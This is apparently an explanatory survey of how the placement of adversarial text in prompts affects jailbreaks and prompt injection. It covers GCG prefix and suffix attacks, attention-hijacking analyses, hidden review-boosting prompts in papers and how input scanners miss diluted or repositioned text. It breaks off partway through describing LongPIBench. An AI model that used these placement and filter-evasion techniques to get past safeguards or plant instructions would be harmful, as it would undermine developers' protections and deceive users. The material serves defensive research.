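# Adversarial text at chosen positions in long prompts, and how input-scanning defences handle it

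## What the attacker controls and what the scanner sees

Adversarial text is text that someone puts in a language model's input to make the model do something its developer or user does not want. The model might answer a request it ought to refuse, or drop the user's task and do a different one. Research on these attacks deals mostly with their wording, but the text's position also matters a good deal. The text can come before or after a request, on the first page of a document or the fortieth, in a user's message or in a web page that the model fetched. Its position can change how strongly the model reacts and whether a defence that inspects the input detects it.

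An *input scanner* is any component that inspects the input before the main model answers. Some scanners are guard models, which are classifiers (often language models themselves) that label text as safe or unsafe. Others are injection detectors, which classify whether text contains a planted instruction.

### Tokens, templates and roles

A language model reads text as tokens, short pieces that may be a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. English text averages roughly four tokens for every three words. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

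Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a document of 20,000 tokens, about 15,000 words. An attacker has planted a 60-token instruction in it, two or three sentences telling the assistant to do something else. The document fits comfortably in a current model's context window, and the planted text makes up 0.3 per cent of the document.

Those proportions are ordinary. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *LongPIBench*, a set of tests for planted instructions in long inputs, that a single academic paper can exceed 10,000 tokens, while most earlier tests used inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens. The same 60 tokens added to a 200-token email would make up 23 per cent of the result. If a scanner gives the whole text one score, the hostile part counts for far less in the long document than in the email. This weakening of the signal as the hostile share shrinks is called dilution.

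The model receives the document as part of a single sequence of tokens, although the conversation appears on the screen as separate messages. A chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, joins the messages and inserts control tokens to mark where each one starts and who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, shows how little these markers are standardised. It describes two chat models, trained from the same base model, that mark a user's message differently and would each perform drastically worse with the other's markers.

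Each message is labelled with a role. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions and usually comes first, the user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's own replies. Agents, which are models that can browse or run programs, also have a tool role for text from outside, such as a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order of authority, in which system text outranks user text and the model should treat tool text as information rather than commands. Developers train models to respect such a ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives every instruction an authority level for the same purpose.

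### Kinds of hostile text

Three sorts of content turn up in the research, and a defence that works on one may be useless against another.

Adversarial tokens are machine-optimised text that the attacker, here the user, adds to a request to make the model comply even though the developer's rules forbid it. A program selects the tokens by trying changes and keeping those that make the wanted answer more probable. The resulting text is usually unreadable, so a language model assigns it a very low probability, which a filter can measure without interpreting the text.

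An injected instruction is a readable command that someone plants in material the model was only meant to process, as in the 20,000-token document. Most of the literature calls this attack prompt injection, and here the user is the victim. Such material is untrusted content, which the model should read but not obey. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default.

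An injected instruction can be an ordinary English sentence. "Recommend this supplier" is a normal request from a manager to an assistant, but it is an attack when it appears in the supplier's own brochure. The detector therefore has to find a command in a place where only information belongs. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an older problem in web security, where attackers type database commands into a form. Web developers strip or encode the dangerous characters. With a language model, there are no such characters to remove, because instructions and data are both ordinary language, so a filter has to work out what a sentence is for.

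A harmful passage buried in harmless text may not contain any instructions to the model. For example, the 60 planted tokens could instead be a threat against a named person or directions for making a weapon, with the other 20,000 tokens unchanged. An injection detector could pass this document and be correct by its own definition. A guard model should flag it, but this is difficult because nearly all of its input is harmless.

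Attackers can also attach optimised tokens to a readable injected instruction, as Geng and colleagues describe. The planted text then contains a command and is also statistically unusual, so a gibberish filter may catch an injection that it would have missed in plain prose.

### What "position" means

Researchers use "position" to mean at least three things. The simplest is token offset, the number of tokens before the hostile text, counted from the start of the input or of the document. The second is message role, the label on the message that contains the text. The third is where the text sits relative to the task instruction, which is whatever the legitimate user or developer asked the model to do.

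The planted text's offset in the prompt, its order relative to the user's request, and its message role can vary separately. Suppose the planted instruction begins 15,000 tokens into a document of about 20,000 tokens. If an application puts the request for a summary before the document, the planted text comes about 15,000 tokens after the request. If the application puts the request last, the planted text comes about 5,000 tokens before it. The offset is nearly the same in both cases, but the order of the two instructions is reversed. Either application might paste the document into the user's message or deliver it as a tool result, and that choice changes the role but not the offset or the order.

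Experiments do not always vary these separately. If the request comes first, moving the planted text from the front of the document to the back increases its offset, moves it further from the request and brings it closer to where the model starts its answer. A finding that "the end" is more effective could reflect any of these changes, so one has to check how the experimenters assembled the prompt before applying the finding to a different application.

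Ye and colleagues found that the later a piece of text appears in the prompt, the less strongly the model's internal activations represent it as a system message. This decline is steady and occurs whatever the text's role tag.

### Who chooses the position

A user who writes the whole prompt has the most freedom, because they can put adversarial tokens before, inside or after their own request. On a commercial service, their text normally stays in the user role. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can also fill in the other roles, including the opening words of the model's reply. Hugging Face documents this prefilling as an ordinary feature for getting answers in a set format.

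A third party who controls one document, such as a job applicant with a résumé, can put an instruction anywhere in it but does not decide which role the document will have or whether the request will come before or after it. Geng and colleagues test their defence against a very strong version of this attacker, who can place the instruction at the beginning, middle or end and also knows the request, the system prompt and the model's parameters. Few real applicants know any of that, but the assumption is still sensible for testing a defence, because any attack available to a weaker attacker is also available to this one.

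The third party often controls less than a whole document. Many applications assemble their input from several sources. For example, a shop summarises customer reviews, a search engine combines news articles, and an agent picks a tool from descriptions written by different companies. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) calls each source's contribution a segment and studies an attacker who controls exactly one. The attacker knows the general task, such as summarising reviews, but not the exact wording of the instruction. He does not know how many segments there will be, and he need not have seen any of the others. Most importantly, he does not know their order. The provider may sort the segments by date, have no natural order to follow, or shuffle them so that nobody can exploit their arrangement.

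The input is a concatenation of *n* segments in one of *n*! possible orders. Six segments allow 720 orders. If the 20,000 tokens of the running example were 100 reviews of 200 tokens each, the number of orders would have 158 digits. But the attacker probably cares most about which of the 100 places his review gets, because that determines how much clean text follows it.

The unknown order of the segments hampers attacks that ignore it. Many earlier methods assume that the planted text comes last, and Wang and colleagues observe that clean segments after it weaken the effect considerably. In their tests on Llama-4-17B, with one contaminated review among 100, two existing attacks succeeded in 7.0 and 0.2 per cent of cases. Some earlier attacks on systems that retrieve passages from a database had much better reported results, but their designers assumed that the attacker supplied most of the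 retrieved passages, so order mattered little.

Those low figures do not establish that shuffling is a defence. Wang and colleagues designed their own attack to work across orders, and they report success close to 100 per cent in most of their settings with one contaminated segment among 6 to 100. For closed models, whose parameters the attacker cannot inspect, they prepared the segment on open models, and it remained highly effective against GPT-4o. Although they were measuring their own attack, their results are enough to show that an attacker can plan for an unknown order.

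| Attacker | Token offset | Message role | Place relative to the task instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who writes the prompt | Chooses it | Usually fixed as user | Chooses it |
| Third party with one document | Chooses it within the document | Application decides | Application decides |
| Contributor of one segment | Chooses it only within the segment | Application decides | Application decides |

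An attack is position-constrained if its text can appear only at certain places in the prompt. The attacker may choose this constraint, or he may control only those parts of the input.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

The best-documented case of an attacker with one document comes from academic publishing. Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025) reported that 17 English-language preprints contained concealed instructions telling AI tools to judge them favourably. The lead authors belonged to 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white letters or extremely small type. A few dozen planted tokens in a paper of 10,000 or more is close in scale to the running example.

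These authors controlled every page and put their instructions in different places. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025) describes one immediately below the abstract. *Publish to Perish* (2025), a study of such attacks, mentions another at the very end of a paper, and The Decoder (2025) notes others at the beginning or in the middle. These scattered examples don't show which position was most common or whether any worked better than the others.

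Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search on 7 July and found 18 papers. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, and three included a detailed outline of the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to admit. Much of the wording was nearly identical across papers, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound because an author could plant the text in the version for reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

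One co-author, a professor at Waseda University, defended the practice to Nikkei as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to reconcile with the wording of the hidden prompts, because a trap for such reviewers would not need to ask for praise. The machine-learning conference ICML made the same distinction in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. ICML considers a hidden prompt acceptable if it is meant to detect AI use, but an attempt to subvert the process if it seeks a favourable review, even though the conference forbade reviewers to use AI for their reviews.

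Whether the hidden text works depends partly on the reviewer's request. In Lin's tests, it had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for a negative review or critical comments.

The case also shows that a scanner and a human reader may receive different text from the same document. White letters are invisible on a white page, but a program that extracts the file's text includes them, and nothing in the token sequence marks them as hidden. Lin recommends comparing the extracted text with what a character-recognition program reads from an image of the page, and looking for words that appear only in the extracted text. This check detects hidden text, so an instruction in ordinary black type would pass.

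### From input to output

In the running example, an application takes the document, adds the request for a summary, applies the chat template and sends the resulting prompt to the model. A scanner may check the text before or after the application assembles the prompt. If the scanner flags something, the application can refuse the input, or remove the suspect tokens and send the rest to the model, as in the design by Geng and colleagues.

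Where the attacker places the text affects how diluted it is. In the earlier example of 100 reviews of 200 tokens each, if one review consists of 60 planted tokens and 140 innocent ones, a scanner that checks each review before assembly gets a text that is 30 per cent hostile. After assembly, the share is 0.3 per cent. A single long document has no such divisions, so the scanner must read it whole or cut it into windows, which are stretches of tokens that it scores one at a time. A scanner that gets the document without the user's request cannot determine whether the user wanted the assistant to carry out instructions in the document, such as the steps of a checklist.

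Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It needs a baseline, because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants without an attack. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 100 synthetic papers to review and counted a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 as success. Three papers got such a rating without an attack, and all 100 did with the plainest kind of injected instruction. In their code-review test, the model approved 13 of 100 changes without an attack and 34 with the same plain attack, so the attack did not cause much of that 34 per cent. With 100 cases, the margin of error can reach almost 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between attacks mean little.

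A scanner can flag clean text or miss an attack. Suppose an injection detector checks 1,000 clean documents and 100 with a planted instruction. It flags 20 of the clean ones, a false positive rate of 2 per cent, and passes 15 of the attacked ones, a false negative rate of 15 per cent. If the model follows the planted instruction in 80 per cent of those 15, the attack succeeds in 12 of the 100 attacked documents, so the attack success rate for the whole system is 12 per cent.

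Because attacks are usually rare, a false positive rate of 2 per cent can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If an office processes 10,000 documents a day and 10 of them contain a planted instruction, this detector catches eight or nine and raises about 200 false alarms.

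## Adversarial tokens before, inside and after a short request

The effect of position is easiest to study when the request is short and the user writes the whole message. The user takes a request of about one sentence that the model would normally refuse and adds perhaps 20 adversarial tokens before it, after it or between two of its words. There is no long document to dilute the tokens' effect, so if one position works better than another, the cause is probably how the model processes a sequence.

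### What a token can influence

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list in each of a few dozen layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation, in proportions called attention weights. Text-generating models restrict this mixing with a causal mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the token at position *i* can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Without the mask, a model in training could attend to the next token instead of learning to predict it.

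Because of the mask, a token before the request can change how the model represents every word of the request. A token inside the request can do this only for the words to its right. A token after the request cannot change how the model represents any of those words. It can influence only the few control tokens that close the user's message and open the reply, and then the reply itself.

Early tokens also have more chances to influence later ones. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the earlier a token appears, the larger the number of later tokens that attend to it. Some of its influence is indirect, because later tokens also attend to intermediate tokens that contain information from it.

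For example, suppose a sequence has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's representation draws one-third from each token. In the second layer it again takes a third from each, but the second token's representation is already half made up of the first. The first token's share rises to 61 per cent, and the third token's own share falls to 11 per cent. After a third layer, the first token's share is 79 per cent.

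Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this. Under a causal mask, and with some limits on the size of the model's weights, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as layers are added. Their theorem covers networks made only of attention layers. Real models also carry each token's own representation forward from one layer to the next, and many encode position in a way that weakens attention to distant tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, account for this carrying-forward and find that, at realistic depths, the competing effects often give the two ends of the input more influence than the middle, a U-shaped pattern.

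These theories describe a general tendency that does not depend on what the text contains. They suggest that adversarial tokens could work from either end, but do not predict which end will work better for a particular model and request.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Most of the experiments use one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It needs access to the model's parameters, so researchers run it on open models. Its goal is narrower than a complete harmful answer. GCG looks for tokens that make the model likely to *begin* its reply by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model which has started to comply will usually continue. The quantity it minimises, called the loss, is

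loss = −log *p*(compliant opening | prompt),

so a lower loss means that the compliant opening is more probable. The program repeatedly replaces single tokens, using the model's gradients to judge which replacements look promising.

Zou and colleagues assembled AdvBench, a test set that includes 500 harmful requests. Most later work in this area has reused it. With tokens optimised separately for each request, GCG succeeded on 99 per cent of requests to Vicuna-7B and 56 per cent of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models. A single sequence of tokens optimised on 25 requests also worked on 100 new ones, with success rates of 98 per cent on Vicuna and 84 per cent on Llama-2.

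Zou and colleagues left the user's request intact and put the adversarial tokens after it. The loss does not require this placement, since their formula lets the program change tokens at any chosen set of positions. In one of their experiments, the adversarial tokens made up the entire user message. But the attack became known as a suffix attack, later refinements kept the suffix, and researchers who tested models or defences against GCG usually tested only that placement.

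### The same attack from the front

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) questioned the convention in *Beyond Suffixes*, a short paper from February. They drew 100 requests at random from AdvBench and attacked five open chat models of about seven billion parameters each. They ran one version of GCG that optimised tokens after the request and another that optimised them before it. They then tested each set of tokens in both positions, without optimising it again for the new one. GPT-4 graded the replies for harm on a five-point scale, and only the highest score counted as a success.

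The table shows success rates when the attacker has access to the target model's parameters. Under "Either place", a request counts as broken if the tokens worked at either end of it.

| Target model | Optimised in front, tested in front | Same tokens, either place | Optimised behind, tested behind | Same tokens, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
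| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither position was clearly better overall, with prefixes succeeding 52 per cent of the time and suffixes 56 per cent, averaged over the five models. Prefixes did better on Qwen by 15 percentage points, and suffixes on Mistral by 23. With 100 requests, the Mistral difference is well beyond chance and the Qwen difference is probably real. The gaps of 1, 5 and 8 points on the other three models could easily be noise, particularly since GCG makes random choices and the paper reports no repeat runs.

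A suffix is a reasonable default on average but a poor one for some models. A developer who tested Qwen only with suffixes would have reported a success rate of 45 per cent, while the same attack placed before the request would have reached 60 per cent.

The position that works also varies between individual requests. In one of the paper's examples, the model refused a request for a tutorial on manipulating people when the tokens were in front of it, where they had been optimised, but complied when the same tokens were moved behind it. In another example, about disrupting a city's transport, the tokens worked in front of the request and failed behind it.

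The effect is larger when the attacker optimises tokens on one model and uses them on another, as someone attacking a closed commercial model would have to. Counting success in either placement raised the success rate by as much as 49 percentage points, from 24 to 73 per cent, for suffixes optimised on Llama and used on Vicuna.

However, the large gains all came from suffixes moved to the front of requests to Vicuna. The experiment covers 40 combinations of source model, target model and optimised position in which the source and target differ. Four of these gained 36 to 49 points, and no other gained more than 15. Tokens from other models succeeded on Llama and Qwen in only 0 to 5 per cent of cases even with both placements allowed, so a second placement could add little.

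### How much of the gain is a second try

Counting a request as broken if either of two attempts succeeds can only raise the success rate, whatever the attempts are. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the probability that each attempt succeeds. By this formula, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

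Those extra successes can come from chance when a model chooses its words partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, with no adversarial tokens and at a common default setting for randomness. Half the requests drew at least one harmful answer, as judged by a language model. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also found that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37 per cent.

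That kind of luck cannot explain the results in *Beyond Suffixes*, because Eddoubi and colleagues made the models pick the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. Their second attempt uses a different input, but almost any other change to the input, such as a different run of tokens at the same end, might also have broken a few more requests. The paper has no control for this, so some of the gain could come from trying a second input rather than from changing the position.

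If the second placement were exactly as good as the first and independent of it, the combined success rate would be 1 − (1 − *p*)². Requests vary in difficulty, though, and both attempts tend to fail on the hard ones, so the expected combined rate is lower. For prefixes attacking the model they were optimised on, the observed gains are mostly far smaller than the formula gives. On Qwen, the formula gives a rise from 60 per cent to 84, but moving the tokens raised the rate only to 61. Vicuna is the exception, with 99 per cent observed against 97 from the formula.

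The transferred suffixes on Vicuna show the opposite pattern.

| Suffix optimised on | Tested behind | Either place | Expected from an equally good, independent second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25% | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen | 15% | 52% | 28% |
| Mistral | 19% | 63% | 34% |
| Llama | 24% | 73% | 42% |

In all four rows the combined rate is well above what a second attempt of equal quality should give. Each added success is a request that succeeded only with the tokens in front, so the gain is also the minimum success rate for front placement alone. For the Llama suffixes that minimum is 49 per cent, twice the 24 per cent they achieved when placed after the request. Tokens that other models had produced as prefixes also succeeded on 48 to 54 per cent of requests to Vicuna when placed in front. On Vicuna, tokens optimised on other models worked better in front, so position accounts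 for much of the largest gains.

It is less clear why Vicuna is so sensitive to adversarial tokens at the front of a request. The model is weakly defended. When Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 requests to a Vicuna-7B model with no attack, their language-model judge counted 24 per cent of the replies as harmful. Eddoubi and colleagues used different settings and a different judge, so the comparison is rough, but their transferred suffixes, which succeeded 15 to 25 per cent of the time, may have produced no more harmful replies than the requests alone would have. Any unfamiliar text in front of a request may disrupt Vicuna's refusals. Putting random tokens there would have tested this, but Eddoubi and colleagues report neither that control nor a rate for the requests on their own.

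Changing the tokens while keeping their position fixed can produce gains of similar size. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request, all in the usual place after it, and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 47 per cent with the best single short suffix to 87 per cent, and on GPT-4 from 35 to 47 per cent. A fair test of position would therefore allow equal numbers of attempts, for instance by comparing two different suffixes with one suffix and one prefix.

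### Every position in a request

Adversarial tokens can also go between the tokens of a request, so a 15-token request has 16 possible positions, including the front and the back. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested every position in 50 AdvBench requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each position in turn, they inserted five adversarial tokens, ran GCG for 100 steps and recorded the final loss. The position with the lowest loss varied a great deal between requests, and it was not the end in any of the 50.

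The end never came first in the scan, which is fairly good evidence that it is a weaker place than average on this model, under these conditions, but does not show that it works badly. A request has many places, so the end would rarely win even if all of them were equally good. With 16 equally good places and noisy results, the end would be expected to win about three times in 50, and would never win in about 4 per cent of such experiments. For longer requests, it would be even less surprising if the end never won.

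The test conditions also differ from those of a real attack. Jeong and colleagues had many positions to test, so they kept each run short, with five adversarial tokens and 100 steps, compared with the 20 tokens and 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used. The positions that did best in these short runs may not do best in longer ones. The scan also measured loss rather than whether the model gave harmful answers. A lower loss means that a compliant opening is more probable, but the model may still refuse, either immediately or after such an opening.

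This may explain why the scan seems to conflict slightly with the results of Eddoubi and colleagues on the same model, where suffixes succeeded slightly more often than prefixes (40 per cent against 35). The two findings are compatible if the best position is usually somewhere inside the request, because suffixes can then beat prefixes without ever being the best option. But no one has confirmed this for Llama-2 by running full-length attacks at each interior position and checking the answers.

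For someone designing a defence, the scan's more important result is that the best position for adversarial tokens changes with the request. A defence that assumes any fixed position will therefore have gaps. Jeong and colleagues report that a filter that erased text only from the end stopped every ordinary suffix but missed many attacks with tokens elsewhere.

### Attention as an explanation

Researchers have tried to explain these differences by examining the model's attention weights, since an adversarial token can matter only if a later token attends to it, directly or through other tokens.

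The scan in *SlotGCG* supports this idea. Jeong and colleagues looked at the upper half of the model's layers and measured how much attention the template's closing tokens, just before the reply, gave to the inserted tokens. Positions that received more attention tended to have a lower loss. The pattern across positions was also fairly stable from the start of the optimisation to the end, which suggests that it depends more on the request than on the particular tokens.

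A correlation like this could arise without attention causing the success. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, had already tested causation for suffixes, mainly on the small model Gemma2-2B. They took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the closing template tokens, and the model then consistently refused. Blocking attention from the suffix to later parts of the reply had much less effect. They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then worked.

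These interventions show that for GCG suffixes, the route through the last few tokens before the reply is necessary and usually sufficient for the attack to work. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the suffix dominates those tokens, leaving the harmful request with very little influence on them. Refusal seems to be determined at about that point, so the suffix plausibly works by outweighing the request just when a refusal would form. Weakening the strongest 1 per cent of the links from the user's text to the template tokens cut the success rate from 60 per cent to 9 on Gemma2, 16 on Qwen2.5 and 24 on Llama-3.1, and lowered scores on general ability tests by about two points or less.

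Eddoubi and colleagues then found a different attention pattern for prefixes. In successful suffix attacks on Llama-2, the later layers gave the adversarial tokens a good deal of attention, as the earlier work would predict. In successful prefix attacks, most layers gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial tokens. The earlier layers gave the prefix more attention than the later ones did, though not in every case, and the other four models showed the same general trend. This suggests that an attack can succeed without heavy attention to the adversarial tokens in the later layers.

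The findings disagree partly because the two groups measured different things. Jeong and colleagues compared positions within a request and measured attention from the template tokens before the reply. Eddoubi and colleagues compared the adversarial tokens with the request, measured attention from the reply's tokens, and included only successful attacks. A prefix could receive less attention than the request but more than it would at a worse position. Without failed attacks, the *Beyond Suffixes* data cannot show whether attention correlates with success among prefixes.

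Attention weight is also an incomplete measure of a token's influence. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the content that the weight multiplies, so a token with a modest weight can still contribute a lot. For most of their analysis, they used a measure that combines the two.

The causal mask suggests another explanation. The request's tokens can attend to a prefix but not to a suffix, so a prefix can act early by changing how the model represents the request, while a suffix has to act after the request has been represented without it. When later layers attend to the request, they also take in the prefix's influence, which an attention plot would show only as attention to the request. This is the indirect influence that Wu and colleagues describe, and it is consistent with the higher early-layer attention to prefixes. If so,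 prefixes and suffixes defeat refusal through different mechanisms.

That account is plausible but untested. Applying Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking test to prefixes would settle it, cutting attention first between the prefix and the request and then between the prefix and the template tokens. Their study covered only suffixes. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest also examining refusal directions, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a refusal.

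So far, there is strong evidence that attention to the final tokens drives suffix attacks, but late-layer attention is a poor indicator of prefix attacks. A defence that flagged text with unusually high late-layer attention would probably miss many of them. The link-weakening defence might have the same limitation, since it acts on the route that suffixes use.

### Why a single test position understates the risk

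An attacker who writes the whole message can put adversarial tokens in a position the developer did not test. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked Vicuna with tokens only at the front, the attack failed on 17 of 100 requests. When the same tokens could go at either end, it failed on one. On Llama-2 the corresponding numbers were 65 and 64. The risk that front-only testing misses therefore varies widely between models, and a developer cannot know it without testing more than one position.

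Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose a general measure for this problem called union coverage, the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack breaks. It can never be lower than the success rate of the best single variant. The difference between the two is the share of requests that the best variant fails to break but another variant breaks.

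They applied it to two attacks that do not use GCG, and they did not vary token position. Across three open models, union coverage exceeded the best single variant by 18 to 33 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the most resistant model, the best of 36 variants succeeded on 17 per cent of requests, and at least one variant succeeded on 43 per cent. Token position is another setting of the same kind, and Eddoubi and colleagues in effect measured union coverage for two positions.

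Even their combined figures probably understate the worst case. They did not re-optimise the tokens after moving them to the other end, and they did not try the interior positions that did well in the scan by Jeong and colleagues. They report the prefix and suffix versions separately, so the number of requests for which at least one version succeeded could be higher than either column shows.

Union coverage also has a drawback, because it assumes an attacker who can keep trying. This is realistic for someone with a chat window or an open model, but less so where every refused request is logged and an account can be suspended after a few refusals. An attacker with one attempt cannot choose the best position for each request with hindsight, so the success rate of the best single position is closer to the actual risk than union coverage is.

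A best-of-many success rate should not be compared with a single-attempt one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. If a developer tests a defence with suffixes alone and a critic replies with the best result from 16 positions, the critic's number will be higher even if position makes no difference. A more informative report would give the rate for each position, the combined rate, and the rate for the same number of different attempts at one position. Comparing the last two would show how much position adds.

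### How far the results carry over

The models in these experiments are small and mostly old. Llama-2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and all five models in *Beyond Suffixes* have about seven billion parameters. Commercial models are much larger, have had more safety training and are often protected by an input scanner. Eddoubi and colleagues tested these five without one.

The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. They also vary for older systems, depending on how the tester runs the attack and judges the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on 50 requests and scored the replies in three ways. On Llama 2, the success rate was 34 per cent when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 18 per cent with a language model as judge, and 4 per cent with a trained classifier. On the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 74, 28 and 24 per cent.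 GCG evidently still works on some newer small models when the attacker has their parameters.

Attackers do not have the parameters of closed models, so they must rely on tokens optimised on other models, which may not transfer. Transfer was already unreliable in 2023, when the combined suffixes of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 47 per cent of requests to GPT-4 but only 2 per cent of those to Claude 2. In the 2026 experiment, tokens from other models almost never worked on Llama-2 or Qwen2.5, whether placed before or after the request. Position made a large difference to transfer only on Vicuna, the model with the weakest refusals, which gives little reason to expect similar gains on a well-defended commercial model.

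The direction of the effect also varies between models. Qwen and Mistral are about the same size but were more vulnerable at opposite ends, so a result from one model is little help in predicting which end would be worse on another. A developer would have to measure it again for each new model, and perhaps after each round of safety training.

The causal mask, however, is common to text-generating models of this type, whatever their size. It lets text at the front, but not at the back, alter how the model represents the request. It is therefore reasonable to test both ends, and some places in between, on a large model too, although the difference may be small. The distances in these experiments are also very short, since the front and back of an AdvBench request are usually no more than a few dozen tokens apart, while those of a long document can be thousands of tokens apart.

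## Hostile text at the front, middle or end of a long document

A planted instruction sometimes, but not always, works best at the front or back of a long document and worst in the middle. Earlier results with harmless text suggest this pattern. Researchers tested whether a model could find the answer to a question in a long input, and first noticed there that a model may make poor use of the text between the front and the back, which can be 20,000 tokens apart.

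### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They changed that passage's position, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and counted correct answers.

With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8 per cent of questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 53.8 per cent when it came tenth and 63.2 per cent when it came last. With no passages, it scored 56.1 per cent, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle. Researchers call an advantage for early text *primacy* and an advantage for late text *recency*. Together they produce a U-shaped curve of accuracy by position.

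Some models in the same study were exceptions. Claude-1.3's score varied by only about four percentage points with the passage's position. LongChat-13B did much better with the passage at the front, but no better with it at the end than in the middle. The smallest Llama-2 models did better with the passage at the end, but almost no better with it at the front than in the middle.

Training may explain part of this. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on two simple memory tasks. Recency appeared when the task favoured the latest items, and primacy when the model had to recall items from anywhere in the input equally well. The causal mask and attention sinks both contributed to primacy. Attention sinks are tokens at the start of the input that attract a large share of attention whatever they contain.

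Later work has found several different curves. Herasimchyk and colleagues still measured a peak of influence at each end of the input at 2,048 tokens, but the size of the peaks varied between models. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested questions about images, with retrieved passages. The first position was far better than the middle, but the last was no better than the middle in five of six combinations of model and test set. A review of earlier studies in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes some models as favouring earlier text and others as favouring later text, with the balance shifting as the input gets longer.

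The layout of the prompt can matter as much as the model. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) repeated the question-answering test with ten passages on small models. Some were state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. These showed recency but no primacy, while a transformer of similar size showed both. Putting the question only before the passages reduced the state-space recency advantage from 7 percentage points to 1. Putting it both before and after produced a primacy advantage of 10 points where there had been none. The layout tests were exploratory and covered at most 200 questions, but they suggest that some of the apparent advantage of text at the end of the input comes from being close to the question.

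All of these tests moved a fact, but a planted instruction works only if the model obeys it. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, gave five models 538 questions, each with up to ten rules for the answer, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. A program checked whether the answers followed each rule. Compliance fell as the number of rules grew, from 88 to 66 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers found no consistent link across models between a rule's position in the list and compliance with it, though they had suspected that the models were losing the rules in the middle.

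That result covers an easier situation than prompt injection. A list of ten rules is short, all the rules came from the same user, and Elder and colleagues had removed outright contradictions. A planted instruction may be thousands of tokens from the user's request and often conflicts with it.

### LongPIBench

*LongPIBench*, released in August 2026, tests planted instructions in inputs of several thousand to tens of thousands of tokens. Liu and colleagues chose four tasks that an office might use a language model for, and gave the attacker a matching goal for each.

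| Task | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Reviewing a research paper | A rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 |
| Screening a résumé against a job description | A verdict of "qualified" |
| Reviewing a change to a program | Approval of the change |
| Summarising an email thread and drafting a reply | A link of the attacker's choice in the summary |

Each task has 100 synthetic documents, which GPT-5 wrote in stages so that the parts would fit together. There is also a set of real documents for each task: papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected in 2024, résumés from a careers website, code changes from GitHub, and emails made public during the Enron investigation.

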